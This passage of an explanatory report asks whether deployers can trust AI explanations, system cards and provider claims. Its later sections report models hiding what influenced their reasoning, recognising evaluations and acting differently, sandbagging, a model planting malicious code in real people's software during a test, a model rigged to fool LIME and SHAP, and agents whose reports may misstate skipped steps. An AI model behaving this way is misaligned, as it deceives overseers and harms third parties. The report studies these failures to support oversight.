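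The planned test found no significant difference between conversation and the dashboard in how well people understood the AI, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation was better. People who used the language model also gave reasons for their decisions that matched the AI's most important features less well than the other explanation groups' reasons did. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which exploring explanations leads people to overestimate how well they understand the system.

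Fluent explanations may be a problem even when people don't converse with the AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several styles of written explanation with showing only the prediction. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, but much of the increase came on predictions that were wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. They were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation.

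### What the meta-analyses add

The most relevant meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), pools results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set options. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no AI (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants).

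Even that small gain may be overstated, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. Haag also found no significant difference between feature importance, counterfactuals and examples. Each may still suit different tasks, but a bank shouldn't expect much from changing the format alone.

Two other meta-analyses test whether people and AI do better together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision-making tasks. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

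*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the same researchers' earlier work, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies, and covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

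*AutoAnalysis* also found that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Haag's result, because the two make different comparisons. Haag compares explained advice with unexplained advice, while *AutoAnalysis* compares people who have AI with people who don't, across experiments that differ in many other ways. Explanations could produce the pattern in *AutoAnalysis* by persuading people to defer to an AI that is better than they are. *AutoAnalysis* cautions that its comparison doesn't show cause and effect. For a deployer that has already decided to display the AI's advice, Haag's comparison is the better guide.

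### Competence cue or cost of checking?

One account of these results is that people take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, so they follow its advice more often whether or not it is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which explanations increased trust regardless of their quality. The loan experiment by He and colleagues fits this account well, since explanations made people change their minds more often without making them more accurate.

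*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they would gain from it. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier, and otherwise changes little.

Simple arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose that the AI is wrong 10% of the time and that acting on a wrong answer costs the user 10 points. A check that catches every error saves 1 point on average (0.1 × 10). A sensible user will therefore skip a check that takes 2 points' worth of effort and make one that takes 0.5. More generally:

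value of checking = chance that the AI is wrong × loss from acting on a wrong answer × share of errors that the check catches

| Situation | Chance AI is wrong | Loss | Errors caught | Value of checking | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10% | 10 | All | 1 | 2 | No |
| Explanation makes checking quick | 10% | 10 | All | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Explanation is quick to read but exposes few errors | 10% | 10 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
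| No explanation, higher stakes | 10% | 50 | All | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Quick explanation, better AI | 1% | 10 | All | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |

These numbers are invented and assume that users can correct any error they find without further effort. They still show why over-reliance is not always careless. A user who skips the 2-point check makes the right choice for themselves, even though one decision in ten will be wrong. The last row suggests that users will read even good explanations less often as AI improves.

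The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. A loan officer does the checking, but a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant. If the officer bears only a tenth of a 10-point loss, a perfect check is worth 0.1 points to the officer and 1 point to everyone together, so the officer will skip even the 0.5-point check. Whatever the explanation looks like, a bank can change this by allowing time for checks or by auditing refusals.

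Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some versions highlighted the AI's suggested path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the error.

On small and medium mazes, the line did not reduce over-reliance. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people with the line accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Following a line is much easier than solving such a maze alone. With written directions ("left, up, right, up") instead of the line, people over-relied about as much as those with no explanation. In a test with 15 people, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

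The written directions are the hardest result for the competence-cue account to explain. They gave reasons, as the line did, so they should have increased over-reliance, but they had no detectable effect. The loan experiments are equally hard for the cost-of-checking account to explain. Explanations that are hard to check should make no difference, but in He and colleagues' experiment they made people give up correct answers much more often.

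The accounts are compatible if an explanation can also change how likely people think the AI is to be wrong. Suppose that a fluent explanation reduces the effort of checking from 2 to 0.5 but convinces the user that the AI is wrong only 4% of the time. The expected benefit of checking now seems to be 0.4, which is less than the effort, so the user doesn't check, although the actual expected benefit is 1. A list of directions through a maze probably isn't persuasive enough to have this effect, but a well-written case for refusing a loan may be. No experiment here measured people's estimates of the error rate before and after an explanation, which would test this directly.

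Users seem to save their attention for cases where they expect a problem. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's response before making their final decision. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice, as it did for everyone in the case with the hidden instruction.

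Skimming an explanation for a conclusion one already believes saves time. But if a loan officer and the model misjudge an applicant in the same way, the officer is unlikely to read the explanation closely enough to notice the error.

### Can the user verify the answer?

Fok and Weld go further than the account based on the effort of checking, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Their example is also a maze. Finding a way through may require searching every passage, but checking a proposed path only requires following it. Many famous problems in computer science are similarly slow to solve and quick to check. A person who can check quickly can accept the AI's right answers and work only on the cases where it fails, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

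They sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification:

- In 21, it did not, and the combination of person and AI did not beat both of them working alone. One of these was about treating sepsis.
- In three, it did not, and the combination did beat both, but showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had the same effect. Two of these come from Bansal and colleagues.
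- In five, it did, and the combination beat both. The tasks were mazes, trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public, so knowing the outcomes could have influenced their judgement. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful because Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as one in which the AI did better alone. A stronger test would have independent judges rate how easy each explanation is to verify before anyone runs the experiment.

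The argument does explain why the form of an explanation matters so little. Highlighted text works well for checking where Einstein was born if it marks "Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia. But it works badly for judging whether a film review is positive, because an AI can highlight the praise at the start and miss the disappointed conclusion. The user has to read the whole review to discover the mistake, which is the work the AI was meant to save.

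| Task | Explanation | How the user could check the answer | Effect compared with unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | Highlighted path | Follow the line and look for walls | Less over-reliance, higher accuracy |
| Large maze | Written directions | Trace each step on the maze | No reduction in over-reliance |
| Beer and book reviews | Highlighted words | Read the whole review | No gain in accuracy |
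| Loan applications | Dashboard or chatbot | No direct way | More over-reliance, no clear gain in accuracy |

An explanation can also help by revealing an obvious flaw. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely improves decisions. An AI often reaches a wrong answer for a plausible reason, so the explanation reveals no flaw. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and a user who rejects the reason may reject the answer too. A user who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

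Loans pose a more basic difficulty, because one applicant may repay and another with identical details may default. No explanation of the application could tell them apart. Fok and Weld therefore object to judging reliance by how each case turned out, as the reliance ratios do. They would ask whether the user followed whoever was more likely to be right, the user or the AI, given the information available. This criticism is fair for loans, where luck plays a large part in the outcome, but it is weaker for mazes or factual questions, where a careful user could have known the answer.

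Some workplace tasks resemble the encyclopedia task more than the loan decision, because people can easily check the AI's output against a source. If an AI summary of a job application mentions a nursing licence and links to the relevant line of the CV, a recruiter can check the claim in seconds. But links can't show that the summary is complete. A recruiter who finds that every linked claim is correct may become too confident in a summary that omits the applicant's best qualification.

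Explanations that are of little use for single decisions may still help people choose a system. A hospital committee can look at feature importance across hundreds of patients and notice that a model treats asthma as a sign of low risk. The committee has time, compares many cases, and needs to find the flaw only once. Fok and Weld likewise expect explanations to be more useful for finding faults in models, auditing them, and learning about a task than for judging one recommendation.

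### How stakes and expertise change the result

Higher stakes should give people more reason to check the AI's suggestions. In the maze task, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found the opposite on a different task. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of imaginary creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. For one group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For the other, the disease was life-threatening and £4.50 was at risk. The high-stakes group took longer to decide but followed wrong advice more often.

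The tasks may explain the difference. In a maze, more effort leads to an answer people can be sure of. Johnson's participants had to weigh several ambiguous symptoms, and the images gave them no way to be sure, so thinking for longer may have made them doubt themselves more than they doubted the AI. In the formula, raising the loss doesn't make a check more valuable if it catches no errors. Johnson's experiment was small, though, and it tested advice without explanations. The two groups also rated the task as equally important, so the difference in stakes may not have felt very real.

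If Johnson's result holds more widely, telling a loan officer that a decision is important will not make up for an explanation the officer can't check. The bank would do better to give the officer another source of evidence, such as bank statements or a call to the applicant.

Expertise should help for a similar reason, because people who know the subject can check explanations more easily. For example, a person must know where the lung ends to notice that a highlighted mark is outside it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, cites earlier research in which non-experts were more prone to over-rely on AI because they were less able to judge whether it was right. In *AutoAnalysis*, online crowd workers also benefited less from AI than other participants. That finding covers all kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show that experts make better use of explanations.

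In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from biased predictions, even though the clinicians were qualified to make the diagnoses. Knowing how to read an X-ray is different from knowing what a marked area on it implies about the model. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people who enjoy hard thinking were no more accurate with explanations than people who don't.

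Listing the laboratory values that raised a sepsis alert's score helps a nurse spot a wrong one, which is still the strongest practical case for explaining the alert. If all the values are correct, the nurse can't tell from the list whether the patient has sepsis, but the list may still make the alert more convincing. A hospital could find out which effect is larger by giving its nurses test cases and showing the list to only half of the nurses. Some cases would contain a planted laboratory error, and others would have correct values but a wrong alert. The list should help with the planted errors. If it also makes nurses accept more of the other wrong alerts, the hospital will have to weigh the two effects, or have the software flag suspect values without displaying the rest.

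## Can a deployer trust what a system and its maker say about it?

Deployers get most of their information about an AI system from the system itself and its provider, so they need ways to judge how much of it to believe. A loan officer gains nothing from carefully studying an explanation that misdescribes the model. A hospital can read a whole system card and still be misled, because a model that behaved well in its provider's tests may behave differently in use.

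### How LIME and SHAP approximate a model

Explanations of a scoring model often come from a separate program that analyses the finished model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a refused loan in four steps:

1. It creates many artificial applicants by varying the real applicant's details.
2. It runs them through the model and records the scores.
3. It gives the most weight to the artificial applicants who most resemble the real one.
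4. It fits a simple formula to those scores, such as a sum with one weight for each detail. The weights are the explanation.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published a year later, uses a method from game theory to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the average among the applicant's details. It takes the details one at a time and records how much each one changes the average. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. A model with 66 inputs has too many orders to try, so programs sample them or use shortcuts.

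Both methods build a simple model that predicts how the complicated one behaves near a single case, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The methods can disagree because they define "near" differently.

Suppose a model gives every loan applicant 70 points, then subtracts 30 if the applicant has no credit history and asks for more than 18,000 euros. The bank refuses anyone below 50. Half of all applicants have no credit history, half ask for more than 18,000 euros, and the two are unrelated, so the average score is 62.5. An applicant with no credit history asks for 20,000 euros and scores 40.

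| Method | No credit history | Size of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −11.25 | −11.25 |
| LIME, trying loans of 19,000 to 21,000 euros | −30 | 0 |

SHAP splits the 22.5-point gap equally because the penalty applies only when both details are present. In LIME's artificial applications, every loan is above the limit, so the amount never affects the score and credit history gets all the weight. Both calculations are correct. Asking for 18,000 euros would have raised the score to 70, but an applicant who saw only LIME's explanation would conclude that borrowing less couldn't help. If the artificial loans had ranged from 10,000 to 30,000 euros, LIME would have given the amount some weight. The explanation therefore depends on the settings as well as the method, and whoever chooses them has some control over it.

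### When an explanation misses the real cause

LIME can expose flaws in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and LIME's highlighting showed that the classifier was relying on the snow.

A deliberately hidden flaw is harder to find. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that judged defendants entirely by race. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often don't resemble real people. Their program detected such cases and switched to a harmless rule, so the explanations often gave an irrelevant detail as the main reason. A dishonest provider could defeat the check in the same way, though the paper doesn't show that any provider has.

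Explanations can also fail without deceit. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested programs that highlight the parts of an image that led to a classification. They replaced a network's weights with random ones, which destroyed what it had learned. Some programs still highlighted almost the same parts. The highlighting looked plausible because it followed the outlines of objects, but it depended much more on the image than on the model.

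An accurate explanation can still hide what matters to the person affected. If postcodes in a city closely track ethnicity, a lender's model can treat ethnic groups differently while every explanation correctly lists the postcode as a factor.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that deployers should use models that people can read directly instead of relying on explanations of black box models. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases misdescribes one decision in ten, and the user can't tell which.

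Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. She argued that the difference in accuracy is often small or absent for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as credit records. Her best-known example is a set of three rules that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, using only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate readable one exists.

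One reply is that there is usually no equally accurate readable model for images and free text. No language model is readable in Rudin's sense. She has worked on image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but the network still determines what counts as similar, and people can't easily read that step.

Another reply is that accuracy sometimes matters more than readability. In the pneumonia project with the asthma problem, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for a standard readable method. But the team found the problem because a rule-based model trained on the same records had learned it as a readable rule, and they decided not to use the network on patients. Researchers later built readable models that matched the opaque ones on pneumonia data, which supports Rudin.

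A readable model also doesn't ensure good decisions. In the experiment on apartment prices, seeing the model's workings made people worse at correcting its large errors. And someone still needs medical knowledge to see that the asthma rule is dangerous.

Rudin's argument is convincing for credit scores and probably for many hospital risk scores. A bank can act on it by asking the provider how much more accurate the opaque model is than a simple one on the same applicants. If the provider has never made the comparison, the bank has no reason to assume that the opaque model is more accurate.

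### Do language models state their real reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Add something that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
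| Writing the text helps the model compute the answer, but the words don't reflect that computation | Alter or shorten the reasoning, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, and check whether performance falls |

In the first and most common test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question and the model answers B. The researcher asks again, adding a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

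In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a deployer shouldn't take detail as a sign of honesty. When the researchers rewarded models in training for using the hints, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

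Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts, or about 29%. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's maker and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Models acknowledged 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of hints about what the user believed.

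Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A more innocent explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a recruiter who sees only the final answer will usually not learn what influenced it.

These percentages are approximate. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword can also appear because the model repeated the hint, not because it recognised the hint's influence.

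Mayne and colleagues object to the hint test itself, because better models will stop falling for hints and the test will then reveal nothing about them. They propose measuring whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. In their experiment, a second model saw a question and the first model's answer, then predicted its answer to a slightly different question, with and without the first model's explanation. The score is:

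normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors (0.09/0.30). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanation of its own answer also helped more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests models have some information about themselves that an outside model lacks.

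About 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models mispredicted the next answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. That looks like a hidden preference, but it was not typical. In the income and breast cancer tasks that Mayne and colleagues describe, the details most associated with misleading explanations were mostly not protected characteristics.

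The result is encouraging, but the predictors were language models, and a busy nurse might gain less. It also concerns explanations of particular answers rather than models' descriptions of themselves, which *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes are largely generic. Training a model to predict its own behaviour improved its predictions on a test of discrimination, but partly because the model had come to behave more like other models. An employer therefore learns little by asking a hiring chatbot whether it is biased.

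An incomplete chain of thought can still help someone catch bad behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures this separately. It changes something that alters a model's answer, then tests whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect the influence. But this benefit may be shrinking. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and Davies and Bearman note that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. However, Anthropic's audits find less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models, though they still find some.

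### What a system card is worth if the model recognises the test

Slack and colleagues had to program their model to behave well when it detected an artificial case. A language model may do something similar without anyone intending it, because it can recognise that a situation looks like a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

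A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that believes it may behave as usual. Anthropic's own measure is closer to what a deployer needs. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it had treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

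A simple calculation shows why that estimate matters. Suppose a card reports that a model broke its rules in 1% of test runs. If the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, the rate in unrecognised runs is also 1%. At the other extreme, it breaks the rules only when it doesn't recognise the test, and then:

rate in unrecognised runs = reported rate / share of runs in which the model did not recognise the test

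If the model recognised the test in 43% of runs, the rate could be as high as 1.8% (1%/0.57). If it did so in 96%, the rate could be as high as 25% (1%/0.04). The same sentence in a system card could therefore describe a fairly safe model or a very unsafe one. Providers could narrow the range by reporting results separately for runs in which the model recognised the test and runs in which it didn't, although the tests it fails to recognise may also differ from the rest in other ways.

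*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while inducing that awareness reduced it. On this evidence, system cards probably make models look somewhat better than they are. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

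A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A model that mistakes real work for a test could do damage that it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real.

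A deployer should therefore treat bad behaviour reported in the card as a strong warning and give less weight to good behaviour, especially if the model recognised most of the tests. The card is still useful, because a model that fails even when it recognises the test is clearly unsuitable, and many buyers would never have run these tests themselves.

The problem mainly affects tests of whether a model deceives, breaks rules or causes harm, and has less effect on ordinary measures of accuracy. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately underperform on capability tests, which would make an accuracy figure too low. A hospital measuring how often a model leaves allergies out of summaries has more reason to worry that the test patients differed from its own.

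### Documents about an older version

A provider can also publish accurate results and then change the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, close to guessing, while the product kept its name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. A company that had tested its chatbot for flattery shortly before the update would have been relying on outdated results.

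An old document can also make a system look worse than it is. The unfavourable independent evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model dates from 2021, and Epic released a substantially different version the next year. A hospital that rejected the new version because of that evaluation would have relied on evidence about a different model.

Outside reviewers also struggle to keep up. Davies and Bearman describe an audit of disclosures in system cards published up to May 2026 that needed substantial updating by October, mainly because of what OpenAI had reported about GPT-6 Astra. A date and version number on every result would at least let deployers see when a document no longer matches the system they are running.

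### What providers gain from saying less

Providers decide which tests to run and which results to publish. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of winning any given test. If one model's provider runs ten tests, its model has about a 95% chance (968/1,024) of winning at least three. The provider can publish only the wins and truthfully report that its model beat the rival on every published test. Before Meta released its Llama 4 models, it tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard that lets companies publish only the scores they choose, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025).

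A provider risks little by describing a system's limits vaguely, since a general disclaimer covers many failures without drawing attention to any of them. Complexity can also hide defects, just as secrecy can. If a provider invents its own measure of error, buyers can't compare the product with others, even when the reported figure is prominent and precise.

Providers can draw criticism for disclosing problems honestly. OpenAI was criticized considerably after disclosing that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, whereas a provider that had never measured this would have had nothing to disclose. Davies and Bearman hope reputational pressure will encourage providers to keep their models monitorable, but they acknowledge that OpenAI released the model anyway.

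The best-documented dispute over accuracy claims in health care concerns Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. According to the Texas Attorney General's September 2024 press release on the state's settlement with Pieces, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the state called "likely inaccurate".

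The law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement requires Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. HIPAA Journal reports that Pieces must also disclose known risks and limitations, and that the agreement runs for five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end it after one. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces paid no money in the settlement and denies wrongdoing. No court ruled on the claims. The California Department of Justice later cited the case as an example of a company "making false claims", which goes further than the settlement does.

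A hospital could hardly have checked the figure. If "1 in 100,000" refers to summaries, it would have to read about 300,000 of them without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below the advertised one. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The hospital would also need to know which errors Pieces counted as severe. When a claim is too precise for any customer to test, the provider should have to show how it arrived at the number.

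The US Federal Trade Commission brought a clearer case in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company advertised 98% accuracy, but the commission alleged that the tool scored only 53% in independent tests on general text. Its model was trained mainly on academic writing. An employer screening cover letters could have found the gap in an afternoon by testing the tool on letters whose authors it knew.

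### What a deployer can check without the provider

Testing a system on the deployer's own cases, called local validation, addresses many of these doubts. The cases are real, so they suit the intended use and give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The provider doesn't choose the measure, and the result applies to the version in use.

Accuracy is not enough, however. The University of California San Francisco reported bias in a tool that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book them. The tool led clinics to double-book poor and marginalised patients more often than others, according to the California Department of Justice. Even perfectly accurate predictions could have had this effect. A hospital would find the problem by comparing what happened to different groups of patients, as well as checking how often the predictions were right.

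Repeating a small test after each update takes less work than repeating the whole validation. Suppose a system that drafts replies to customers is right 95% of the time. After every update, the company checks a fresh sample of 200 replies. It expects ten errors and investigates if it finds 16 or more. If accuracy hasn't changed, the check will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 90%, the check will detect the drop about 86% of the time. It would often miss a smaller drop, and it can't detect very rare errors.

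Deployers can test explanations too, without seeing inside the model. The bank in the loan example can rerun the application with a smaller loan and find that LIME's zero was misleading. An employer can adapt the hint test by taking applications a language model has already assessed, adding a note that a manager dislikes the candidate, and running them again. If the verdicts change and the stated reasons mention only experience and qualifications, the employer knows not to treat those reasons as a full account.

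Few deployers can test for deception or dangerous capabilities, so they depend on outside evaluators. AISI tests leading models before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Davies and Bearman identify five indicators of monitorability that they consider most useful. They found that each indicator has been reported by at least one company, but that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all omit some of them. They want qualified outsiders to see models' raw reasoning, because otherwise nobody can reproduce the companies' results. Outside evaluation removes the provider's conflict of interest, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested.

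AI agents carry out tasks by using software, and a log of their actions is better evidence of what they did than their own account. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by what people can learn from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence. If an agent reports that it checked a job applicant's references, the log should contain the emails or calls. The employer should store the log where the agent can't edit it and compare a random sample of reports with the logs, because an agent that skips a step may still write a convincing report. A log can show that the agent never contacted the referees, but not why.

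## What can transparency protect against, and where are other safeguards needed?

Governments required companies to disclose information long before they applied such rules to AI, and researchers have studied the results for loans, medical consent, restaurants and hospitals. Many legal scholars concluded that disclosure does little for the people who receive it. Economists found cases where disclosure changed how sellers behaved, though not always for the better.

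### Three arguments against relying on disclosure

The most sweeping critics of mandated disclosure are two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. Their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) argues that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) traces the failure to lawmakers, companies and readers. Lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the state little and offends hardly anyone. Companies have reason to follow the wording of a mandate, but little reason to make sure anyone understands the result. Readers get far too many difficult documents about unfamiliar choices. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that a person would need hundreds of hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited.

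The points about lawmakers and companies also apply when the reader is a hospital. Colorado's lawmakers, for example, resorted to notices and explanations when they weakened their AI law. The point about readers applies only partly, because a purchasing committee is paid to choose and can hire help. But organisations can also have too much to read. Suppose a hospital has 40 AI tools, each updated four times a year, and every update comes with a 30-page document. That makes 4,800 pages a year, or 160 hours of reading at two minutes a page. A large hospital can spare someone for a month, but a small clinic probably can't.

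Ananny and Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* that people often assume that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. A reader may see a system without understanding it, particularly when it combines software with people and keeps changing, and a reader who does understand it may have no power to make anyone act. Professional deployers have some of that power. A bank can refuse to buy a model, change its settings or switch it off, but it usually can't change the model itself. A small employer may have to accept whatever terms the provider offers.

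Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, make a related argument about the right to an explanation that many people read into the GDPR. To benefit from this right, a person has to know that a system was involved, ask for the explanation, understand it and then contest the decision. Each step takes time and skill, and the people a system harms most often have the least of both.

Edwards and Veale also point out that many harms fall on groups, and that an explanation given to one person can't reveal them. A woman who is refused a loan may get a faithful account of how her income and debts counted against her, and still have no way to discover that the model refuses equally qualified women more often than men. The bank could discover this by comparing its thousands of decisions. A right that depends on individual complaints therefore relies on the people least able to detect such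 harms.

### How disclosure can work with few readers

The US government withdrew its model-card rule partly because it saw no sign that anyone had used the cards. But a document can have an effect even if few people read it. A provider that has to publish its error rate may lower the rate first, and a few experts may read the document and act on everyone else's behalf. The subtitle of *TMI?*, Bubb's review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, is accordingly less final than their verdict. It describes the best design for disclosure as still to be determined.

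Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known example of transparency protecting the public. In 1998, Los Angeles County began having restaurants display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Diners need no expertise to understand a letter grade, and owners have reason to clean their kitchens even if only a few customers would leave over a bad one.

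The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness is now weak. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began. Illness then fell by about as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The higher hygiene scores are also ambiguous, because an inspector can be generous to a restaurant that is one point short of an A. Erlei and colleagues still count hygiene grades among the cases in which disclosure improved sellers' practices and shifted demand. Grades may have had both effects without reducing illness, which is what diners cared about.

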